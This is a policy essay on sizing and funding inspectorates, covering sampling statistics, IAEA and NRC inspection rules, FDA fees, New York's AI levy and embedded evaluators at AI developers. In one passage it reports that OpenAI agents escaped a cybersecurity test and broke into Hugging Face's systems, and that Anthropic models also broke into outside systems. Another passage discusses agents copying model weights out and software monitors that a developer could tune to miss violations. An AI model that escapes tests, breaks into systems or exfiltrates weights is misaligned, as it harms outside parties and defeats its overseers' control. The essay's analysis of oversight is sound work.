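A laboratory with a million records therefore needs only five more checks than one with 10,000. But this holds only if the number of violations grows in proportion to the number of records. If someone has falsified a single record to hide a stolen vial, an inspector must check 95 of 100 records, or 9,500 of 10,000, to be 95 per cent sure of finding it. Random checks are good at finding widespread carelessness but can easily miss a single deliberate act, which may be the greater danger in a laboratory that works with pathogens.

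The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every violation she sees. If she notices only 60 per cent of them, she needs about 500 checks instead of 300. She can also sample only the records that exist, so if the laboratory never wrote down a forbidden experiment, she has to find it another way, for example through orders for materials or interviews.

### Sites, kinds of work and hours

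An inspector who spreads 300 checks across a laboratory may learn little about any one part of it. Suppose the laboratory does four kinds of work in equal amounts, and the only violations are in 1 per cent of the records of its animal experiments. The records with violations are then 0.25 per cent of the total, so she needs about 1,200 checks, or 300 for each kind of work. Each kind may also require a different specialist, so a laboratory that starts a new kind of research may need a new team. Running twice as many of the same experiments requires hardly any more inspectors.

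Separate sites also increase the number of inspectors needed. Inspectors might use one sample to cover two buildings with the same manager and procedures. If different managers run them, good records in one building are weak evidence about the other. Inspectors also have to travel between sites.

A facility that operates for longer hours needs more inspectors. Keeping one inspector present around the clock, every day, takes three eight-hour shifts a day, or 1,095 person-days a year. If each inspector spends 200 days a year on site, after leave, training and office work, the agency needs five or six people to fill that post.

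### The rule for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Paragraph 80 of INFCIRC/153, its model agreement for parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, limits how much routine inspection a country has to accept in a year, using a formula based on the type of facility and the amount of material, E. Under the agreement, a person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours, and a person-year is 300 person-days.

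| Type of facility | Yearly allowance in person-days |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 |
| Other plant with plutonium, or with uranium enriched above 5 per cent | 30 × √E, with a minimum of 450 |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E |

E is the amount of material, in "effective kilograms", that the plant holds or handles in a year, whichever is larger. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the figure is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment. So 100 kilograms of nearly weapons-grade uranium at 90 per cent count as 81 effective kilograms, and 100 kilograms of reactor fuel at 4 per cent count as 0.16. Facilities with five effective kilograms or less have at most one routine inspection a year.

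A plutonium plant with 900 effective kilograms has a ceiling of 30 × √900, or 900 person-days of inspection a year. A plant with four times as much material (3,600 effective kilograms) has a ceiling only twice as high, 1,800 person-days. Below 225 effective kilograms the minimum of 450 person-days applies, so the ceiling stays the same if a plant grows from 50 to 200. The minimum is enough for one inspector to be on site for a shift every day of the year, with 85 person-days left over.

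The agreement does not explain the square root, but the sampling formula suggests why it is a reasonable compromise. The number of checks needed to detect the loss of a fixed share of the material hardly grows with the size of the plant, while the number needed to detect the loss of a fixed amount, such as enough plutonium for one bomb, grows roughly in proportion to it. The square root grows at a rate between these two. Reactors can have a fixed allowance because their fuel comes in separate items that inspectors can count and seal, whereas someone at a plant that processes powders or liquids could remove a little at a time.

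Even so, more inspectors may not be enough at the largest plants. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent. Up to 80 kilograms, enough for several bombs, could go missing within the margin of error, and doubling the number of inspectors reading the same instruments would not reduce that margin. NPEC's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* reports that in 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the IAEA could not, for technical and political reasons, meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants.

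Politics also shaped the rule. Countries with large nuclear industries feared that inspections would hold back their companies. Werner Ungerer, who represented West Germany in Vienna, counted the limits on inspection among the guarantees against "undue interference" (Ungerer (1971), in *Safeguards*). In the same collection, Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company wondered whether the negotiators would have written the paragraphs on how often to inspect differently if they had had more time.

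A ceiling on inspections protects the country being inspected, but an inspectorate for dangerous research mainly needs a minimum that a sympathetic government cannot quietly cut. The agreement does let the IAEA exceed the ceiling with special inspections if it thinks a country's information is inadequate. The IAEA may also make some randomly chosen routine visits without notice.

Actual inspections can fall well below the ceiling. The agreement tells the IAEA to take account of how good a country's own accounting is, among other things. Avenhaus, Gupta and Kraemer (1971), in *Application of Criteria in a Safeguards System*, proposed a way to calculate the reduction. They scored the country's accounting system and the difficulty of diverting its material, each from 0 to 1, and suggested that

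share of the ceiling = 1 − 0.82 × accounting score − 0.082 × difficulty score

With scores of 0.8 and 0.5, a plant with a ceiling of 900 person-days would receive about 270. With perfect scores, it would still receive a tenth of the ceiling. The researchers chose the weights by judgement, and made a good accounting system count ten times as much as material that is hard to divert. This saves effort if the accounts are honest, but it sends the fewest inspectors to a country that is good at falsifying records. An AI developer with impressive internal monitoring could benefit in the same way, so inspectors should test the monitoring before they reduce their visits.

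In 2021 the IAEA spent more than 14,600 days in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says in-field verification back above pre-pandemic levels*. That is an average of about 11 days per site. Its staff spent another 2,135 days in quarantine. The time spent at each site varies widely because the IAEA concentrates on the sensitive stages of the fuel cycle, a focus it reaffirmed in a document on its safeguards (IAEA, 2014). Patrick Roberts of Virginia Tech has warned that IAEA inspections may increasingly fall short as more countries build nuclear plants, according to NPEC's *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*. He recommended clearer measures of performance and more authority to inspect, among other reforms.

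### Staffing in other industries

The amount of inspection varies enormously between industries. The table converts staff numbers into person-days, assuming that each inspector works 200 days a year and spends all of them on the facilities.

| Facilities | Inspection staff | Person-days per facility a year |
|---|---|---|
| Eight largest US bank holding companies, 2014 | 15–20 each | 3,000–4,000 |
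| US nuclear power plants | Typically two resident inspectors each | 400, plus visiting inspectors |
| Gulf of Mexico platforms before the 2010 spill | 55 for more than 3,000 | Fewer than 4 |

A large bank received about a thousand times as much attention from inspectors as an oil platform. Some of this difference is reasonable because a bank holding company has thousands of staff in many lines of business, while an inspector can walk round a small platform in a day. But the ratios only reflect how many inspectors governments were willing to pay for, and the Gulf's ratio is a poor one to copy.

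Inspectors in the Gulf had fewer than four days for each platform, including travel and paperwork, so they could make the required visits and do little else. The bank teams could follow up something odd in a report or spend a month on one question. An agency therefore needs some staff with no scheduled visits, so that they have time to investigate what other inspectors find.

### The 2026 plan to cut nuclear inspections

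Camacho (2026) reported in *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* that in March 2026 the NRC was close to completing plans to reduce safety and security inspections at power plants. The wider reorganisation would also close the office that coordinates nuclear security and emergency response, and create one to license and oversee new types of reactor.

An internal document proposed cutting yearly inspection hours by 40 per cent, according to Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*. Resident inspectors would stay, so the cuts would fall on other inspections.

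| Type of inspection | Proposed cut in hours |
|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness | 56% |
| Security | 48% |
| Radiation protection | 38% |
| Reactor safety | 30% |

Jeremy Groom, the acting head of the NRC's reactor office, told staff in a video that the plants had largely taken control of security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness, and that inspections in these areas produced few findings. Scott Burnell, an NRC spokesman, said that yearly inspections had averaged more than 1,900 hours since 2018 while safety and security had steadily improved. He said the agency could adjust the hours again if performance changed. The five commissioners had not yet approved the plan when Nilsen reported it.

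The sampling formula partly supports the NRC's argument, because the last checks add much less than the first. If an inspector makes 180 checks instead of 300, her chance of finding a fault that affects 1 per cent of items falls from 95 to 84 per cent, a fairly small loss for 40 per cent fewer checks. For a fault that affects only 0.1 per cent of items, however, the chance falls from 26 to 16 per cent, a loss of more than a third.

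A low number of findings is also weaker evidence for cutting inspections than it seems. Plants may keep their emergency plans in order because they expect an inspection. If so, their performance will decline when inspectors come less often, and the NRC would find the decline harder to notice because much of its evidence comes from the inspections it wants to cut. If 300 checks find no faults, the NRC can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of items are faulty. If it cut those checks by 56 per cent, to 132, finding no faults would only show, with the same confidence, that fewer than about 2.2 per cent are. Faults in emergency preparedness are particularly worrying because a plant can run normally for years with a bad evacuation plan.

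An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant safety problems the plants had missed. The employee did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident, but thought inspectors would overlook more and more staff would leave. Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the NRC, pointed to the Fukushima disaster in Japan, where regulators had let inspections be done by the operator, which overlooked safety problems. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, thought a reduction could be acceptable if the agency evaluated it carefully.

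The NRC could test its claim before cutting inspections everywhere. It could reduce inspection hours at a random half of the plants for two years, then send the same independent team to every plant without notice. If the plants with fewer inspection hours had no more faults than the others, the agency would have much better evidence for its claim than a record of few findings.

### Estimates for AI

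Stein and colleagues argue that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union may need hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI. They divided the number of people who do similar work at US regulators by each industry's revenue, then multiplied by US advanced AI revenue in 2024, which they estimated at $25 billion.

| Industry | Auditing staff at the public body | Equivalent for a $25 billion industry |
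|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities, radio devices and accounting | 30 or fewer each | Fewer than 30 each |

They expect AI to resemble the industries near the top of the table, partly because a few companies dominate the market. In such industries, public bodies tend to do more of the auditing themselves, which takes more people than supervising private auditors.

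Revenue is a poor measure of how much there is to inspect, as Stein and colleagues accept. If AI revenue were ten times as large, aviation's ratio would give 6,000 to 9,000 people, even if the same few companies were training the same number of models. The highest estimate also rests on about 36 staff and a US nuclear cybersecurity market that Stein and colleagues put at only about $0.36 billion, so a small error in either number would change the result by hundreds of people.

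They also estimated the work directly. Eleven experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits said how many people it would take to audit one new model within one to three years if the risks proved high. The largest tasks were:

- expert attempts to draw out dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons
- tests of whether the model can deceive people or copy itself
- studies of how people behave when they use it
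- studies of its wider effects on society

Each of the larger tasks would take between 10 and 100 people for a month. Smaller tasks, such as checking the company's data and security, bring the total to roughly 55 to 460 staff-months per model. The range is wide because, according to the experts, the work depends on how new the model's abilities are and what testing equipment already exists. They also gave their estimates in early 2024, when AI models could do far less by themselves.

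Existing public teams for digital regulation can be much smaller than this. The European Commission advertised 50 posts to supervise the largest online platforms, and Stein and colleagues guess that about a fifth of them were technical. An AI inspectorate would need a much higher share of technical staff, perhaps closer to the 70 per cent or more on teams that audit medical devices.

### An inspectorate of 500

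Suppose a country has six frontier developers and 200 smaller AI companies whose models could cause serious but more limited harm. The table shows how many inspectors the country would need if each one works ten months, or 200 days, a year after leave and training.

| Work | Assumptions | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent teams at frontier developers | 6 developers × 25 people | 150 |
| Tests of new frontier models | 6 developers × 4 models × 80 staff-months | 192 |
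| Back-checks of those tests | 24 models × 20 staff-months | 48 |
| Smaller companies | 200 companies × 30 person-days | 30 |
| Management, legal work, secure computing and training | Allowance | 80 |
| Total | | 500 |

Each permanent team has 15 general supervisors, at the lower end of the Federal Reserve's range, and 10 people who read the records of the company's AI systems. The 80 staff-months for each model are near the bottom of the experts' range because the permanent team will already know the developer's systems. The four models a year include those a developer uses only internally. At a smaller company, three inspectors spend five days on site and another five preparing and writing their report.

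Excluding support staff, this gives 65 people for each frontier developer and about one for every seven smaller companies. The total depends most on how much staff time testing takes. If each model took 200 staff-months to test, the inspectorate would need 788 people. Doubling the number of smaller companies would add only 30 people to the original total.

The calculation also assumes that new models arrive evenly through the year. If all six developers finished one in the same month, the testing staff would need two and a half months to examine them, and the companies would press for shorter tests. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of approved outside experts for busy periods. The alternative is to employ more people than the agency usually needs, which is hard to justify in a budget.

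Finding 500 qualified people may be harder than paying them. Only 20 of them, three in each permanent team and two for back-checks, would need to be able to judge a leading model's training records, which few people can do. The others could be security specialists, biologists, software engineers, investigators and lawyers, whom the inspectorate could recruit from much larger professions.

### What to count at an AI company

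An inspectorate also needs a way to tell when a developer has outgrown its inspection team. The number of staff used to be a rough guide to how much research a company could do. But in September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely on their own, were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each did a tenth of a researcher's work, together they would do the work of 3,000 researchers, and a company can start thousands more in an afternoon without hiring anyone. Inspectors can still use the number of employees to judge how many people to interview, but not how much work they have to check.

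Computing power is a better measure because it limits both the models a company can train and the number of agents it can run. It is also hard to hide, since large numbers of chips need buildings and electricity. But a company may use its chips to serve customers one day and to run dangerous experiments the next, and better software lets it do more with the same chips.

The number of experiments is closer to what inspectors care about. However, the company decides what counts as one experiment, so it could combine many experiments into one project to get fewer inspectors. The count can also rise without adding risk, because an agent can run a thousand harmless tests overnight.

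Inspectors could weight the amount of activity at a facility by how dangerous it is, as the IAEA's effective kilogram weights uranium by its enrichment. An hour of computing by a model that can plan a cyberattack would count for much more than an hour by one that translates emails. But experts disagree about how dangerous a model is, whereas two laboratories can measure enrichment and agree on the result. Inspectors could probably defend at most three or four broad classes.

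A square-root rule based on computing power would also be hard to follow. If a developer's computing power quadrupled every year, its permanent team would have to double every year, from 25 to 200 people in three years. Few agencies could recruit that quickly, and some of the work would not require it. To find behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of agents' records, inspectors need to read about 300 records, whether the company runs 30,000 agents or 300,000. At an hour each, reading 300 records a week takes about 1,950 person-days a year, so each permanent team in the example has 10 people for this work. To detect behaviour that occurs in 0.1 per cent of records, each team would need about 100 readers, which adds 540 people across the six teams.

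The most dangerous case may be a single agent that copies a model's weights to an outside computer. Inspectors would have to read 28,500 of 30,000 records to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the one that shows the copying, which would take one person nearly 18 years. Only software can read that many, so people would have to check the software. They could insert records of known violations to see how many it catches, and read a random sample of the records it passed as safe. The developer should not know which records were planted. It should also not be the software's only supplier, because it could then adjust the software to miss what it wants to hide.

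## A special tax on for-profit developers

An inspectorate of 500 people needs reliable funding, and one proposal is to tax the companies whose work makes inspection necessary. If taxpayers fund inspections instead, companies keep the profits from dangerous research but don't pay its full cost, so they will do more of it. Supporters add that revenue from the tax would grow with the industry.

The companies may pass the cost on to their customers through higher prices. A charge of 0.25 per cent would add five cents to a $20 monthly subscription. This is arguably fair, since customers also benefit from the research.

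The argument about growth is weaker, because inspectors' work does not grow in proportion to revenue. A fixed percentage of revenue could give the inspectorate far more money than it needed in a boom, and the inspectorate would have to dismiss inspectors in a slump, just when companies were looking for savings. The government should therefore decide first how many inspectors it needs, and then divide the cost among the companies.

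### Fees, levies and general taxes

A government can charge a fee for each inspection, an annual levy, or a tax that goes into general revenue. Suppose an inspector wants to spend another week at a laboratory to look for a missing sample. If the laboratory pays the US nuclear regulator's hourly rate of $337, the extra 40 hours will cost it $13,480, and its manager will ask whether the search is necessary. Under an annual levy, the laboratory owes the same amount however long she stays.

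Under a general tax, the money goes to the treasury and the legislature sets the inspectorate's budget separately. The inspectorate then doesn't depend on what the companies pay, but the legislature could raise $250 million from AI developers and spend most of it on something else, such as roads.

### What nuclear plants pay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges both hourly and annual fees. The law requires it to recover roughly its whole budget from the companies it regulates, apart from certain excluded activities. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts the budget at $971.5 million and the amount to recover at $818.8 million, or 84 per cent. Hourly fees for services such as licensing and inspections should bring in $188.2 million, and annual fees the other $630.6 million.

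The annual fees cover whatever the hourly fees don't. If inspectors bill fewer hours, the annual fees rise, so the length of a visit doesn't change the agency's total income. In 2026 the power reactors' share of the annual fees was $527.6 million, which the NRC divided equally among 95 reactors, at $5.554 million each. Existing reactors pay this flat amount whatever their size, while the rules in eCFR base the fee for small modular reactors on their power.

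Dividing the bill equally works well when many companies share it. When the Palisades plant rejoined the operating reactors in time for the 2026 fees, each of the others saved about $59,000. If six AI developers shared $250 million equally, each would pay about $42 million. If one left, the other five would each pay $50 million.

The hourly rate covers overheads as well as salaries, so it can rise when the agency shrinks. Companies that want a smaller regulator may therefore pay more for each hour of its time. In 2026 the costs behind the rate fell by 3.3 per cent, but the hours available for direct work fell by almost 9 per cent, mainly because staff had resigned, so the rate rose from $318 to $337.

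Developers of advanced reactors pay only $154 an hour, which covers the salaries and benefits of the staff who do the work but not overheads, so taxpayers cover $19.4 million of those. New AI developers might ask for a similar discount, but they aren't necessarily safer than established ones.

The 2026 rule also sets fixed caps on the fees for certain reviews that applicants request. President Trump's May 2025 order called for caps to enforce deadlines. The caps protect applicants from paying for a slow review, but they also give the NRC a financial reason to stop asking questions when a review reaches its cap. They apply to reviews that end in a final safety evaluation, so they do not limit routine inspections.

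### What drug companies pay

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, also charges the companies it regulates. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* explains that a company pays a one-time fee when it applies for approval of a drug and a yearly programme fee for certain approved products. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* reports that for fiscal year 2027 an application costs $4,600,753 with clinical data and half as much without, and the programme fee is $416,857. The base revenue, before inflation and other adjustments, is about $1.515 billion.

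The programme fee probably gives the FDA little financial reason to approve drugs, even though the FDA collects it only on approved products. The FDA starts from the revenue it needs and sets the rates according to the number of applications it expects, so more approvals should mainly lower the fee per product in later years. A single application also brings in only about 0.3 per cent of the base revenue, so the FDA would lose little revenue by offending any one applicant.

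The number of applications varies from year to year, so for fiscal year 2025 the FDA used a ten-year average to limit the effect on its application fee, according to Citeline's *US FDA Corrects Errors, Limits PDUFA Application Fee Increase*. An AI levy based on the number of new models would need similar smoothing, because one developer might release five in a year and none in the next.

The greater risk of leniency comes from the conditions attached to the money. Congress last renewed the fees in 2022, and they expire in September 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. At each renewal the agency commits to performance goals, including timely reviews. Drug companies can therefore press for faster reviews every five years, when the agency most needs Congress to renew its income.

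It is hard to tell from the length of reviews alone whether such an arrangement makes a regulator more efficient or more lenient. Fees pay for more reviewers, but the goals also put those reviewers under pressure to finish. A shorter review could mean that more people read the data or that the same people read less of it. A more informative test would compare the later safety record of drugs approved just before a deadline with that of drugs approved at other times. An AI inspectorate that promised to finish its tests in 30 days in return for a levy would need to check its own decisions in the same way.

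### New York's levy on AI developers

New York has already passed a levy on AI developers, which will fund a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026 as part of amendments to the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier versions of the bill did not include the levy and that California's similar law has none.

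The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires some AI developers to pay "pro rata shares" of all the direct and indirect costs of administering the act. The levy applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer that doesn't pay may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in the state.

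The clause on shares does not specify what they should be proportional to, which matters a great deal for small developers. Suppose five developers with combined revenue of $100 billion fund an office that costs $20 million a year. Equal shares would be $4 million each, which is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $1 billion but less than 0.01 per cent for one that earns $60 billion. If shares were proportional to revenue, the smaller one would pay only $200,000.

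The penalty for late payment is weak by itself. The office can charge $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and recover the unpaid amount. The ban on operating is a much stronger threat, if the state is willing to use it against a company that millions of its residents rely on. The whole act may face a federal challenge, because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that he considers too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, thinks New York's law could be a prime target.

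*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the US advocacy group ARI, proposes that federal examiners inspect developers from the start. It calls for "dedicated funding" but doesn't name a tax to provide it. If private verifiers later took over some of the work, developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator. The regulator would also cap the share of a verifier's income that could come from any one developer. The fund would remove the direct payment that makes client-paid audits lenient, although developers would still choose some of their verifiers.

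### Choosing what to tax

A tax on profit would be a poor way to fund AI inspection, because a developer that spends more than it earns would pay nothing. Companies can also move profits abroad. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, note that multinationals avoid tax by transferring digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. The table compares four other tax bases.

| Tax base | How a company could avoid it | Company with few sales but dangerous research | Universities, non-profits and government laboratories |
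|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sell through a separate company, or bundle AI with other products | Pays little or nothing | Pay little unless they sell services |
| Computing power | Train abroad, or use methods that need less computing | Pays in full | Pay unless exempt |
| Capital spending | Rent chips instead of buying them | Pays only if it builds its own data centre | Pay for new supercomputers unless exempt |
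| Research staff | Use contractors or AI agents | Pays according to its payroll | Often pay heavily unless exempt |

Revenue is the easiest of these to measure, since companies already report it to tax authorities, but it is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no customers could train a model that helps people make weapons and still owe no tax. Bundling also makes the tax harder to calculate. If a large technology company adds an AI assistant to its office software and raises the price by $5, someone has to decide how much of the price is AI revenue.

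Computing power is closer to what inspectors need to check, and taxing it would cover the start-up. Irwin and colleagues rate such a tax as easy to audit but a high risk to innovation, though these ratings are their own judgements. Mark Thomas proposes a charge on companies that sell computing power, but a developer with its own data centres would escape it unless the law treated the developer as selling to itself.

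A tax on capital spending would mostly fall on whoever owns the buildings, and the amount would jump whenever a company built a data centre. A tax on research staff would tax a developer for hiring safety researchers while letting it run thousands of AI agents without paying tax on them.

Irwin and colleagues would rather tax the tokens (small pieces of text) that a model processes for customers. Developers would add a percentage to each bill, and the cloud companies that run the models would verify the token count. This tax was designed to replace revenue that governments may lose if AI displaces workers. It would be a poor way to fund inspection because it exempts sales to other businesses and would not reach a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

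Governments also use such measures to decide which companies to cover. The 2025 version of New York's bill applied to anyone who had spent over $100 million on computing to train models, including more than $5 million on at least one frontier model. A comment under Zvi's *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a blog post about the bill, argued that it might cover a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on its own specialised models if an intern then spent a few hundred dollars making a smaller copy of a very large public one. Under the final law, the fund would owe the levy only if it also met the revenue test, although frontier developers with less revenue must still report serious incidents. ARI's blueprint uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations as New York's levy, but its second test is $100 million of training costs in the past year instead of revenue, so it would cover the start-up with no customers.

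It would probably be best to charge each developer above ARI's thresholds a flat $10 million a year plus a percentage of its revenue. Six developers would pay $60 million in flat charges, and the remaining $190 million would come from a 0.19 per cent charge on $100 billion in revenue. A developer with no sales would pay $10 million, and one with $40 billion in sales would pay $86 million.

### Non-profits, universities and government laboratories

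OpenAI's structure shows why a tax on for-profit developers is hard to define. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, later created a company that could take investors' money, and kept a non-profit in control of that company. If the non-profit in such a group trained the models and the company only sold access to them, a tax on for-profit developers would not apply to the part of the group that did the dangerous work.

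New York's law avoids this problem because its definition of a large developer does not mention profit. The definition adds together the revenue of every organisation that controls the developer, is controlled by it or has the same owner. A non-profit that trained a frontier model would therefore have to pay if a company it controlled had revenue of more than $500 million. The law does not apply to government laboratories, because it covers only individuals and non-governmental organisations.

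The law also exempts New York's accredited colleges and universities from all its requirements when they do academic research on AI. A university that trained a dangerous model for research would not have to report a serious incident to the new office or help fund it.

Under the eCFR's *§ 170.11 Exemptions*, a non-profit educational institution pays the NRC no licence or inspection fees for a research reactor or for most radioactive materials, but it still needs a licence. It loses the exemption if the licence allows it to do paid work for others, distribute the material, use it on people or work under a government contract. Certain small research reactors owned by federal or state governments are also exempt from fees if they are used mainly for teaching and academic research.

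The exemption for educational institutions cost $13.7 million in 2026. The law excludes this from the costs that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover, so taxpayers, not power plants, pay for it. The NRC once decided to end the exemption from annual fees, but universities petitioned against the change, arguing that their research reactors benefited the public. The agency received more than 200 comments, most in favour of the exemption, according to its *Restoration of the Generic Exemption* (1994).

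An AI levy could follow the NRC's approach. A university would pay nothing for inspections of its own academic research, but it would pay if it trained a model for a company. Government laboratories could also be exempt, since charging them would only move public money from one agency to another. Universities and government laboratories would still need inspections, because a model stolen from them is as dangerous as one stolen from a company.

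### What rate would pay for 500 inspectors

If each of the 500 staff costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, the inspectorate needs $250 million a year, or 0.25 per cent of $100 billion in revenue. The $500,000 estimate seems reasonable given the NRC's figures. NRC employees who do direct work spend an average of 1,481 hours a year on it, which comes to about $499,000 at $337 an hour. The hourly rate includes the cost of support staff, so applying it to all 500 people slightly overstates the total.

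But AI specialists would cost more than nuclear inspectors. If 100 of the 500 staff cost $1.5 million each, the budget rises to $350 million. The table shows the tax rate needed to fund each budget.

| Revenue of the companies that pay | Rate for $250 million | Rate for $350 million |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 1% | 1.4% |
| $50 billion | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| $100 billion | 0.25% | 0.35% |
| $200 billion | 0.125% | 0.175% |

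The lowest revenue in the table is Stein and colleagues' estimate for advanced AI in the United States in 2024. Even the highest rate is below the share of revenue that some nuclear plants pay in fees. A reactor that sells $300 million of electricity a year pays almost 1.9 per cent of that in annual fees, before any hourly charges.

The government should base the levy on audited revenue for the previous year. The figures private AI developers announce are usually unaudited, and many are annualised, typically by multiplying one month's sales by twelve. Suppose a developer's monthly sales rise steadily from $2 billion in January to $6 billion in December. In December it can announce annualised revenue of $72 billion, although it has earned only $48 billion during the year. At 0.25 per cent, the levy would be $180 million on the announced figure and $120 million on the actual one.

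### Protecting a regulator that the industry pays for

The main objection to a levy is that a regulator funded by an industry comes to depend on that industry. A compulsory levy is safer than client-paid audits, because a developer can't take its money to a more lenient inspector. But if the levy is proportional to revenue, a developer with $40 billion of a $100 billion market would provide 40 per cent of the money. By comparison, Washington Mutual provided only about an eighth of its regulator's revenue before the bank failed.

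Suppose inspectors order this developer to stop selling its models for three months, and it loses $10 billion in sales. At a fixed tax rate of 0.25 per cent, the inspectorate loses $25 million, enough to employ 50 people. Its managers would know this when they decided whether to approve the order. If the law fixes the inspectorate's budget instead, the rate rises to about 0.28 per cent and the inspectorate loses nothing. Fines should similarly go to the treasury, because an agency that keeps them has an incentive to invent violations.

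The law should set the formula for calculating the levy's rate, rather than the rate itself. A fixed rate could be wrong within a year if the market doubled, and a negotiated rate would give developers something to bargain over with the inspectorate. The NRC recalculates its annual fees every year and publishes its working papers, so companies can check the arithmetic.

If the treasury collects the levy, inspectors never have to ask for money from a company they may need to close. The treasury could also pay the inspectorate on time even if a developer paid late. A reserve would help if developers went to court and withheld their payments. A reserve of half a year's budget, $125 million, would replace about nine months of payments from two developers that together owed $170 million a year. The inspectorate could build it over five years by adding a tenth to the levy.

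If budgets were fixed for several years, a company could not use each year's spending bill to punish an inspectorate for a harsh report. But the industry could bargain again at the end of each period, as it does with the drug fees. ARI's whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so its inspectors would face the same pressure, though less often. The law could reduce that pressure by keeping the levy and the budget at their existing levels, adjusted for inflation, until the legislature voted to change them.

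These safeguards do less to protect inspectors from politicians who want a weaker regulator. The administration's proposed budget for 2027 would cut the NRC's funding by $78 million, or 8 per cent, and remove nearly 200 posts. An opinion piece in Fierce Network argues that the cut would save taxpayers little and that its real purpose is to weaken the agency. Fees cover over 80 per cent of the NRC's budget, so if the cut fell evenly on all its work, taxpayers would save only about $12 million. The small saving doesn't prove the motive, because the administration may also want to lower the fees that nuclear companies pay.

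A legislature could protect AI inspectors better by setting a minimum number per frontier developer in the law that creates the levy. A later legislature could repeal the minimum, but the executive could not lower it on its own by proposing a smaller budget or leaving posts empty.

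## Outside inspection of AI companies

At the end of 2026, most outsiders who examine leading AI developers from the inside do so by invitation. They work for nonprofits, start-ups and a consulting firm. The developer decides whom to admit and what they may see, and usually has some say over what they publish. These arrangements are only a few months old, so their terms are easier to judge than their effects.

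### The September pledges

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments and whether its models behave as intended.

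Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access, and days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Until then, outside evaluators had mostly tested models shortly before release. Such tests reveal little about the company itself, such as whether managers ignored a warning. An evaluator with an employee's access could read the warning and ask the person who wrote it what happened next.

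### Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic

Six days after the essay, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture owns, will lead the work. It will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess whether they follow their developers' intentions, and test their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

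Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic says that governments or a pooled fund should pay in the long term, but that the work is too urgent to wait for that. Under the deal, Accenture can also evaluate other developers and Anthropic can admit other evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Together that averages at least $400 million a year, more than the $250 million a year that a public inspectorate of 500 people might cost. But the money is for building up evaluation in general, so it doesn't show how much scrutiny Anthropic's own models will receive.

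Accenture also has a large business built on Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's model, Claude, according to Anthropic (2025). Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, in what was Anthropic's largest deployment to a customer. The companies also sell services together to banks, hospitals and governments.

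Faculty's staff may be entirely honest, but their parent company, Accenture, gains when clients trust the product they are testing. A pooled fund would remove the direct payment but not this conflict. Suppose Accenture earns $1 billion a year from helping clients install Claude. If a harsh report from Faculty reduced that business by 10 per cent, Accenture would lose $100 million a year, even if a neutral fund paid for the evaluation.

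On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions are that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.

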